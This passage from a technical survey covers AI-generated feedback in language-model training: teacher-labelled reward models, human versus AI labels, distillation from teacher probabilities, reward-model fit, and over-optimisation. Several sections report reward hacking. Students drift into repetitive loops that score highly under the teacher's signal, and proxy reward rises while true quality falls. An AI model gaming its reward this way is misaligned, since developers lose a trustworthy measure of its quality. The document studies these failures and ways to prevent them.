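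A teacher model's bias toward a certain style can also distort a reward model trained on its labels. If the preferred answer in most pairs is also longer and more neatly formatted, the reward model can predict the labels from length and format. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having the teacher provide more than a choice between two answers.

They first have the teacher correct the losing answer with as few changes as possible. For example, a model asked how to get the last element of a list in Python might suggest `L[0]`, which returns the first element. The teacher changes this to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The reward model then learns from a pair of answers that differ only in the correction.

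The teacher also gives both answers a numerical score, and sees the score of the faulty answer when it marks the repaired one, so that the two are on the same scale. The reward model pays a penalty of

$$\big[(r(a) - r(b)) - (s(a) - s(b))\big]^2$$

where $r$ stands for its own scores and $s$ for the teacher's. If the teacher gives 9 and 4 and the reward model gives 3 and 1, the gaps are 5 and 2 and the penalty is 9. A binary label would have treated this pair like one that the teacher scored 9 and 8. Finally, the reward model keeps practising as a language model on answers the teacher wrote, which is meant to stop it from forgetting how language works while it learns to score.

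Zhou and colleagues trained a small reward model, built from Qwen2.5 3B, on 10,000 prompts with GPT-4o as the teacher. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, the reward model reached 70.3% accuracy with ordinary binary labels and 79.5% with the full method. GPT-4o itself scored 82.4% as a judge. With a much smaller teacher, Qwen3 14B, the full method raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.2%.

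The change is clearer on RM-Bench, where the worse answer in the hard section has the more elaborate style. The reward model trained on binary labels was right there only 13.6% of the time, far below chance, which means it was mostly following style. The full method raised this to 32.2%, still below chance and below GPT-4o's own 48.2%. In the easy section, where style favors the right answer, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. The richer signal therefore reduced the model's reliance on style but did not eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues also report better students after reinforcement learning, which is the more important test.

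### Where human labels still help

The Google trial used PaLM 2, which is long out of date, but no newer trial has replaced it. In April 2026 the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cited it as the evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. Most newer comparisons test the AI's labels rather than a model trained on them, so they show where an AI judge disagrees with people but not how much harm this does in training.

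*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one such comparison, made while its developers were building a large preference dataset. Different kinds of annotators relabelled pairs whose labels people had already verified. On two groups of pairs, language models working alone matched the verified labels 75% and 63% of the time, while people without AI tools matched them 81% and 76% of the time. Language models guided by human annotations reached 87% and 77%. These figures rose to 93% and 84% when the models could also look up similar pairs that people had labelled. The guided models beat people without AI tools mostly on objective questions, where a model with tools is good at checking facts.

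*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies common conditions under which a language model predicts a group's average opinion more accurately than human annotators do, including annotators who belong to the group. For example, suppose individual opinions typically differ from the group's average by 2 points on some scale, and a model's estimate is always off by 1 point. The model is then closer to the average than a typical person is. But the error in the mean of several independent people's opinions shrinks with the square root of their number, so the mean of four opinions is typically off by 1 point, the same as the model, and the mean of a hundred is off by only 0.2. Human labels are therefore most useful where a developer can collect several per question, or where the model's bias is large.

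The bias seems to be large in matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of paired creative texts. On average, they chose the text people preferred in 53.9% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Specialised reward models averaged 58.2%, and the best reached 81.8% in English, compared with 68.7% for the best language model. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that the correlation between AI judges' rankings and those of human panels was typically 0.35 or less, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Different AI judges also often ranked the same ideas differently.

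*LitBench* (2025) reports better results for AI judges. The strongest general-purpose models predicted readers' votes on stories almost as well as models trained on those votes. The results may differ because the datasets use different texts or count different things as a preference, since votes reflect popularity as well as quality. All these judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But *Beyond Correctness* found practically no relation between how well a model reasons and how well it predicts taste, so better reasoning alone may not close the gap.

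Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, note that reward models trained on human labels do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. A strong LLM judge that reasons first does better on those inputs but takes much more compute to run, so they use the judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

A developer can also reserve human labelling for the pairs an AI system is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) label a whole dataset with a language model, train a reward model on the labels and then check how strongly the reward model agrees with each one. They keep the labels it strongly agrees with, which are usually right, and reverse those it strongly disagrees with, which are probably mistakes. People label the doubtful pairs in between, and the process repeats. On two datasets of the kind Lee and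 colleagues used, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Student models trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on the human labels alone, perhaps because human labels contain mistakes too.

This works when the AI labels are mostly right to begin with. Privacy is a harder case because the only standard is what people consider appropriate, for example when an assistant has to decide whether to mention a colleague's illness in an email. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages and other actions by AI agents. Each person marked what an action leaked or left out, chose the better action in the pair and explained why. The researchers then trained small agents on scores from an AI judge, which read what people had written about two earlier answers to the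 same prompt before it compared new ones. The human explanations made the judge more reliable, and the agents' behaviour moved closer to human privacy norms. The judge's scores could also work better than those of a reward model that was trained on all the judgements in advance but had no access to them when scoring.

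## Experiments that use a teacher model's probabilities as the reward

A developer can also train a student on a teacher's token probabilities, without having the teacher grade the student's answers. In most of these experiments, the teacher had learned from a program that checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, so researchers could test the student's answers for correctness without human raters. Students usually gave more correct answers after training, and some overtook their teachers. In a few experiments, however, students scored increasingly well on the teacher's signal while their answers degenerated.

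### Passing on what a small model learned

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with a reward simple enough to check exactly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to keep its summaries within a set range of lengths. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the resulting change in the small model's probabilities. The large model never received the length reward, but it kept to the range about as well as a model trained directly on that reward. The same method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 39.7 to 49.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judges responses to difficult requests.

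Those students learned from a fixed collection of texts. In Direct-OPD, published in July 2026 by Feng and colleagues, the student learned from texts it wrote itself. The first pair of teacher models was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The student's reward for each token was the log-ratio of the probabilities the two teachers gave that token.

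They tested the method on AIME, a US mathematics contest for secondary-school students, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the teacher, "before" and "after" mean before and after its own reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
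| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

All three students scored higher than the teacher after training, and the two larger ones had already scored higher before it. When Feng and colleagues instead trained R1-Distill-7B to match JustRL's probabilities by ordinary on-policy distillation, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's score, as the theory predicts for a student that copies its teacher.

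A second pair of teacher models came from different developers and was trained on different data. Reinforcement learning had raised that teacher's score on AIME 2024 from 61.8% to 72.5%. Training on its log-ratios raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0% and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3% to 61.2%, both still well below the teacher. The log-ratio leaves out whatever the teacher could already do before its reinforcement learning.

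Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the two signals in sequence, for 300 steps each. They conclude that a student can accumulate gains from separate training runs. Both signals came from mathematics, so the experiment does not test whether training on one skill would damage a different skill learned earlier.

The formula for recovering a reward assumes that the teacher was trained with a KL penalty. In some experiments, Feng and colleagues trained their own teachers without this penalty, and the log-ratios still improved the students. The method therefore seems to work as long as reinforcement learning moved the teacher's probabilities in a useful direction, even if they didn't reach the optimum the theory describes.

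### Whether it is cheaper than training the large model directly

Improving Qwen3-1.7B took about 4 hours on 8 Nvidia A100 chips. Feng and colleagues compare this with Polaris, another group's project, which reached a similar score by reinforcement learning on the same model with 32 of these chips for at least a week. Polaris used at least 168 times as much chip time, but that figure leaves out the chip time somebody else had already spent training the teacher.

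In a fairer comparison, both routes started from scratch. On 32 chips, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for R1-Distill-1.5B and about 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Versions of the small model saved every 300 steps each served as a teacher for the large one. Teachers from step 600 onwards produced students that scored higher on AIME 2025 than the large model did after a comparable time in direct training. The teacher from step 300 gave a weaker signal. In a similar test, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, followed by transfer, brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5%, the same as direct training.

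These results come from fairly short training runs. A large model can find solutions that a small one never produces, so direct training might overtake the transfer if it ran longer.

### Reruns by other groups

AIME 2024 and 2025 are old enough that the student models may have trained on their problems. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Direct-OPD with the same two pairs of teacher models and used those contests only to choose which saved version of each student model to test. They then tested the chosen versions on 93 problems from AIME 2026 and two rounds of HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. All three contests took place after the student models were released.

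| Student | Before | After, JustRL teacher | After, QuestA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 |

The weaker students do improve, but the stronger ones improve little or not at all. In this rerun, Qwen3-4B with the JustRL teacher gained about 5 points on each of the older contests but only 1.5 on the new problems. Choosing the best saved version by its score on the older contests probably explains part of that difference.

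*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger students and added coding. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, separately for mathematics and coding, and used the resulting models as teachers for three larger Qwen3 models. The mathematics teacher's score rose from 24.8% to 56.1% on seven tests, and the coding teacher's score rose from 37.6% to 55.4% on five tests.

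| Student and subject | Before | Plain imitation | Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| 14B, mathematics | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| 30B, mathematics | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| 8B, coding | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| 14B, coding | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| 30B, coding | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 |

Direct-OPD beat plain imitation in all six cases, which is good evidence that the log-ratio is the better signal when the teacher is smaller than the student. The gains in mathematics are less impressive than their size suggests, because much of the training may have restored an ability that the model already had. Qwen3-8B started at 29.2% on AIME 2024 in this experiment but at 77.3% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, presumably because they let it reason at length before answering.

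### Going beyond the teacher

*Learning beyond Teacher* tested a student and teacher of the same size. The experiments began with Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning turned off. Reinforcement learning turned one copy into a mathematics specialist and another into a coding specialist. Fresh copies of the original model then trained on the specialists' probabilities, with the reward multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 1.5.

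With factors below 1, the student's accuracy and the length of its answers fell between those of the original model and the teacher. On four mathematics contests, the student scored 46.5% with ordinary distillation (a factor of 1) and 48.0% with a factor of 1.25, compared with the teacher's 46.0%. Too little training of the teacher does not seem to explain the student's higher score, because another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, while the student had trained for 50 steps. At a factor of 1.5, the results became unstable.

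The same approach can merge several specialist models into one. The student works on problems from each specialist's subject, and that specialist supplies the reward for those problems.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student fine-tuned on the specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Student, factor of 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
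| Student, factor of 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The student trained with a factor of 1.25 was the only one to beat both specialists on every test, though by small margins. A student could overtake its teacher only when the two had the same size and origin. In mathematics, a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%, while its student, Qwen3-4B, scored 42.6% with ordinary distillation and 45.3% with a factor of 1.25.

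That comparison used the student's own starting version as the reference model because the larger teacher's earlier version was unavailable. *Learning beyond Teacher* tested reward correction using the two 4-billion-parameter specialists to teach Qwen3-1.7B. The student's average score improved in both subjects.

A student that outscores its teacher has not necessarily learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* tested this using ordinary distillation with two teachers. Distillation from one of them, JustRL-1.5B, raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when the experimenters gave the untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and checked the solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. Training had made correct answers more frequent on problems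 the student could already solve occasionally. This fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which only reweights answers the student can already give.

### Teachers with equal scores and unequal students

A teacher's own test score is a poor guide to how useful its signal is for training a student. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two teachers from Qwen3.5-9B for each of three kinds of task, one by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They then chose versions of the two with similar scores and used each to train a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B by on-policy distillation.

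On tasks that involve operating a mobile phone, the original model succeeded 17.7% of the time, the teacher trained by imitation 22.8%, and the teacher trained by reinforcement learning 23.4%. The imitation-trained teacher's best student reached 19.9%, recovering 44% of its teacher's gain over the original model, while the other teacher's best student reached 24.2%, or 115% of its teacher's gain. The two students differed by only 15 successes in 351 attempts each, but students of the reinforcement-learning teachers also did better at geometry problems and at locating items on a screen.

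Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the teachers' parameters less than imitation had. They suggest that a student learns more easily from a teacher that has stayed close to the model they both started from. The evidence is a correlation across three kinds of task, so some other difference between the two kinds of training could be responsible.

### When students satisfy the signal and get worse

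Feng and colleagues normally cut off the student's training texts after 2,048 tokens, although its test answers could run to nearly 32,000. Training on the opening of an answer was enough to shift the student's later reasoning too. When they allowed 6,000 tokens, the student's probabilities moved further in the direction that reinforcement learning had shifted the teacher's. But after 40 steps, this student averaged 45.6% on the two AIME contests, compared with 48.8% for the student trained on shorter texts. The average before training was 42.6%.

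They also varied the weight of the student's KL penalty. For some combinations of teacher and student, runs with higher reward had lower accuracy, and no single weight was best for all combinations. The reward was therefore unreliable even for choosing between training runs.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2026, describes a more severe failure of ordinary distillation. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Training appeared to go smoothly, and the student matched the teacher's preferences more and more closely. By the end, 99.4% of its answers reached the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 0.2% to 5.4%.

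The cause was visible before training, when the experimenters sorted the student's answers into ten groups by their average reward under the teacher's probabilities. Answers in the top group were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common because they received the highest reward. When JustRL taught a student from its own model family, the top group had the most correct answers, and its answers were shorter.

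Reading the Qwen3-4B teacher's own answers would not have revealed the problem, because only 2.1% of them hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. Although the teacher wrote well, its probabilities poorly measured the quality of this student's writing.

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) explained how repetition can earn a high reward. During distillation, the share of the student's texts that contained repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One phrase, "I hope it is correct", appeared 149 times in a row. In loops like these, the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token predictions had fallen 63-fold after 16 repetitions. When the teacher continued from the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

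In ordinary distillation, a student gets the highest reward by agreeing with its teacher. It can learn to reason like the teacher, or it can write text that almost any language model would continue in the same way. If the student gives a token in a normal solution a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the reward is −0.9. If the student is repeating itself in a loop, both may give the next token 0.99, and the reward is zero. Yu and colleagues call raising the reward with such predictable text *student-induced teacher hacking*. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student's average on nine mathematics tests was 6.9% both before and after distillation, while reinforcement learning on the correct answers raised it to 16.3%.

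The log-ratio between two versions of a teacher can be misleading for a related reason. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the token "5" in one of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions. Reinforcement learning had reduced the teacher's probability for this token from 0.12 to 0.00002, a log-ratio of −8.7, which was the largest in absolute value among the 8,192 positions in that text. But this moved only 12% of the teacher's probability to other tokens. At other positions, more probability moved but the log-ratios were smaller.

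All these failures come from using a token's probability as a measure of its quality. Probability depends on what usually follows the preceding text, which the student wrote. When that text is similar to the teacher's own, a probable token is often a good one, but training also rewards the student for reaching text where this is no longer true. The usual shortcut of crediting each token only with its own reward makes this worse, because the token that begins a loop isn't penalized for the thousands of useless tokens that follow.

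### Attempts to prevent the failures

A KL penalty and short training texts keep the student's writing close to text that the teacher can assess. Feng and colleagues adjusted the penalty automatically, which brought the average reward close to zero after an initial phase instead of letting it grow. This removes the student's incentive to seek extreme log-ratios, but it does not detect when the teacher's preferences are wrong on ordinary text.

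A developer can also exclude the worst texts from training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* excluded answers that reached the length limit, although by the end this left only about a tenth of the student's answers for training. The student recovered from its collapse, and its average on four mathematics contests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With two larger teachers, the improvements were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning the student on worked solutions before distillation prevented the collapse and gave an average of 16.4%, partly because that student was better to begin with.

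Yu and colleagues worked on individual tokens. Distilling only the 60% of positions where student and teacher agreed most raised the average from 6.9% to just 7.2%. Using the 20% with the greatest mismatch gave 14.6%. The student still wrote very long answers, and a few tokens dominated its training: the 1% with the most negative rewards supplied nearly half of the total update. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the log-ratio for tokens the student overuses with

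$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}} - 1\right)$$

which never falls below −2. If the student gives a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −0.59, close to the log-ratio of −0.69. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.00001, the reward is −1.99 instead of −10.8. This change raised the average to 18.6%.

A student also receives no reward for tokens it never generates. Among the tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected, the student's median probability was about 0.0002. Yu and colleagues also trained the student to imitate the teacher's 16 most likely tokens directly at the positions where the student neglected them most. With all these changes, accuracy reached 20.3% and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. When the student and teacher were well matched from the start, accuracy was only 1 point higher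 than with ordinary distillation (46.7% compared with 45.7%).

For Direct-OPD, Zhao and colleagues kept only the tenth of positions in each text where the teacher's two versions differed most, using a measure that accounts for how much probability changed. Averaged over four students and two teachers, accuracy on the new contest problems rose from 46.4% to 47.3%. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, training on a random tenth of positions worked as well as training on all of them. But when the student trained only on the tenth with the smallest differences, it ended worse than it started and eventually collapsed. The rewards at those positions were large even though the teacher's behaviour had barely changed there.

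Hou and colleagues looked for rewards that were side effects of the teacher's training. They saved a version of the teacher from halfway through its reinforcement learning and compared the changes in the first half with those in the second. They ignored the log-ratios where the two changes went in opposite directions, and otherwise gave the log-ratios more weight the more closely the changes agreed. This improved on Direct-OPD by 1.2 to 2.7 points in all six comparisons.

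Following the teacher can also hurt the student even when the teacher's preference is correct. For example, the teacher may favour a first step that leads to an elegant proof, which the student then fails to complete. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) therefore weight the teacher's suggestions by how much they improve the student's own chance of success. They estimate this from the student's finished answers and whether each was right, so the method needs no extra attempts. Qwen3-1.7B trained this way scored 2.4 points higher on AIME 2024 than with the other methods they tried, including ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning. Results in coding were mixed, and ordinary distillation did better on one of the tests.

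This last method needs a correct answer for every training problem. The others don't need one during training, but their developers still used accuracy on mathematics problems to choose settings or decide which version of a student to keep. For a task with no answer key, a developer would need another way to make those choices, and the reward is a poor guide.

### Tests on preferences

There is much less evidence for tasks judged by human preference. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of chatbot replies, then transferred the resulting change to a 7-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o-mini compared the student's replies with replies that people had preferred. The student won more often than a model of the same size trained directly on the human comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found the direct method hard to tune, so a better-tuned version might have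 closed the gap.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, passed preferences from a larger model to smaller ones. Their method, ADPA, rewards the student with the log-ratio of the teacher's probabilities after and before the teacher was trained on preference data. The teacher was Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 rated the students' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10. Training directly on the preference data lowered the score of a student with 0.5 billion parameters by 0.02 and raised the score of one with 1.8 billion by 0.07. The full version of ADPA raised their scores by 0.21 and 0.60. That version first trains the student to imitate the teacher on both good and bad answers, so the log-ratio is not responsible for the whole gain.

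TVKD, a related method from 2025, derives a value function from the teacher and adds it to preference training as potential-based reward shaping. It also improved small students' scores on standard tests. These experiments relied mainly on AI judges and automatic benchmarks, and no new human raters compared the students. They show that preferences can be passed on through a model's probabilities, but the mathematics results are stronger evidence that the signal keeps its meaning.

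A log-ratio may also be less reliable than a separately trained reward model. In 2024 Yong Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on the same comparisons and tested them on five unfamiliar datasets. The log-ratio was less accurate by 3% on average and by up to 7%. In 2025 Noam Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how the two rewards are computed. A log-ratio is a sum over the exact tokens of an answer, so learning to score one wording highly does little to raise the score of another wording with the same meaning. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which can be similar for both wordings. This weakness of the log-ratio matters more for conversation, where a good reply can take many forms, than for a mathematics problem whose final answer a program can check. Both studies compared how accurately the rewards rank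 answers, which does not establish how good a student each would produce.

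## Experiments on the match between a reward model and the model it trains

Anyone can download many of the reward models that lead public benchmarks, which measure how accurately the models rank answers. But a leading reward model may not suit every student. Experiments since 2025 have found that the same reward model can help one student a lot and another much less, even when both students descend from the same pretrained model.

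### Accurate reward models that taught badly

The clearest case is *RewardBench 2*, in which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of the prompts, a reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing is correct 25% of the time. They then checked whether a high benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is in practice.

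The first experiment used reward models to select answers, without training another model. A fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning takes much more computation to test. Each run took two days on 16 chips, so the experiments covered only 17 reward models. The student was always Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model from the same institute that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Another version of Tulu, trained directly on preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

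| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 answers | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu, trained on Tulu's preference data or a mixture including it | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built from Tulu, trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, trained only on other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
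| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they barely improved the student when used to train it. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of only 49.8 raised the student to 60.2. Even with the same preference data, learning rate and length of training, a Tulu-based reward model produced a student that scored 60.4, while two Llama-based ones produced students that scored 54.5 and 55.8. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

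They conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as its student. They use "lineage" in a narrow sense, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Such a small difference matters surprisingly much. The experiment did not test more distantly related reward models, such as one built from Qwen, because reward models that split text into different tokens than the student would have been complicated to use. It is also hard to say how general the effect is, because the experiment had only three Llama-based reward models and one student.

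The source of the preference labels mattered much less than the model trained on them. GPT-4o, a model from another company, supplied the 270,000 comparisons in Tulu's preference data, and a Tulu-based reward model trained on them still worked well for training the student. This fits Malik and colleagues' advice that developers use a successful reward model's data and settings to train a new one from a close relative of the student, instead of reusing the finished model.

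It is unclear why the Llama-based reward models failed. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text generated by the model they were built from, and they may also inherit broader values from it. A student trained on a Llama-based score might therefore drift towards Llama's style without getting better at the tests, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

### Why nearly equal scores teach slowly

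Choosing the best of 16 answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the student learns from those differences. *Reward variance* measures how much a reward model's scores vary across a given student's answers to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student learns slowly from a reward model with low reward variance, even one that ranks answers perfectly.

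Suppose a student model writes poor and fair answers equally often, and an excellent one once in a million tries. One reward model scores these answers 0, 0.001 and 1. It ranks them correctly, but the answers the student usually writes differ by only 0.001, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. Another reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It wrongly ranks the excellent answer below the fair one, but it quickly trains the student to stop giving poor answers. This second reward model is better for training until the student could start writing excellent answers.

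The first theorem of Razin and colleagues gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. It applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Small differences between scores make the first updates small, and the proof shows that they also keep later updates from growing quickly.

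The second theorem shows that, for any student, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves it quickly. The inaccurate one works by giving a single excellent answer a much higher score than everything else. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the student quickly and others slowly. The theorem does not show that accurate ones are usually slow.

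According to the third theorem, the best reward model can depend on the student. For example, two students asked why there are tides might each give a vague explanation 80% of the time. The first student gives a good analogy 19.9% of the time and a good calculation 0.1% of the time, and for the second student these figures are reversed. If the true reward is 0 for a vague explanation and 1 for a good analogy or a good calculation, both students start with an average true reward of 0.2.

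One reward model gives 1 to the analogy and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for the calculation. The variance of such a score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student writes the favoured answer:

| | Student that prefers analogies | Student that prefers calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that favours the analogy | 0.159 | 0.001 |
| Reward model that favours the calculation | 0.001 | 0.159 |

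In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, where each possible answer has its own adjustable score, these are also the initial rates at which the favoured answer's score rises. With each reward model, the matching student therefore learns about 160 times faster at first. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not remove the mismatch, because a student cannot learn from an answer it rarely writes.

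The second and third theorems assume this simple kind of model and exact calculation of each update, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of the true standard. They trained five new reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the student from none to all. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept its ranking perfect but lowered its variance.

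The student, Pythia-2.8B, improved much more slowly with the sixth reward model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (rounds of training), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. ArmoRM's variance was 0.256, compared with 0.630 for the reward model trained only on the student's own answers. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

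The next table shows how well the properties of the six reward models predicted the rise in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy is the average over the student's own answers and other models' answers, and the last column averages that accuracy with reward variance.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
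| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on different examples first | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different model as the true standard | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Each correlation is computed from six reward models, and the one with artificially perfect accuracy and low variance lowers the correlations for accuracy. Variance alone was a strong predictor only for the larger student. Combining accuracy and variance worked better in every experiment, but the combination was still a weak predictor in one, perhaps because the five trained reward models there had very similar variances.

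Razin and colleagues then tested four public reward models on several students. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest rise in true reward for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned themselves, at 0.320 compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others. For Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, it produced the smallest rise, at 0.097 compared with 0.101 to 0.124. As in the study by Malik and colleagues, the two students came from the same pretrained model and differed only in later training. The reversal disappeared when they trained with GRPO, another common form of reinforcement learning. RM-Tulu-V2-8B then had the lowest average for both students, though the differences for the fine-tuned one were within the noise.

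Low reward variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models in the earlier study were good at choosing answers but gave poor results when used for training. Malik and colleagues did not report the variance for their student, so this remains a guess. A developer can measure it with little effort before training by having the student write several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with the reward model.

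### Measuring over-optimisation

High reward variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In the same tests, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every student and was the least accurate on the students' own answers. Students raised its score more than any other reward model's, but their true reward rose no more than with the other reward models, and often less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first carefully measured how such a gap develops. Asking people to rate the student at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised students for a smaller model's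 scores and used the large model to measure the students' quality. The experiment itself therefore transfers judgement between AI systems, from the large reward model to a small one and then to the student.

The small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gain in true quality. They depend on $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting version. The first is for choosing the best of $n$ answers, and the second is for reinforcement learning:

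$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Choosing the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, quality would peak at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1, reached by choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lower the gain to 0.66, even though the reward model would give the chosen answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

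Random errors in the small model's scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the score then reflects a rise in true quality, so optimizing for the score is inefficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Student models that learned from a teacher's token probabilities had a similar problem when they drifted into repetitive text.

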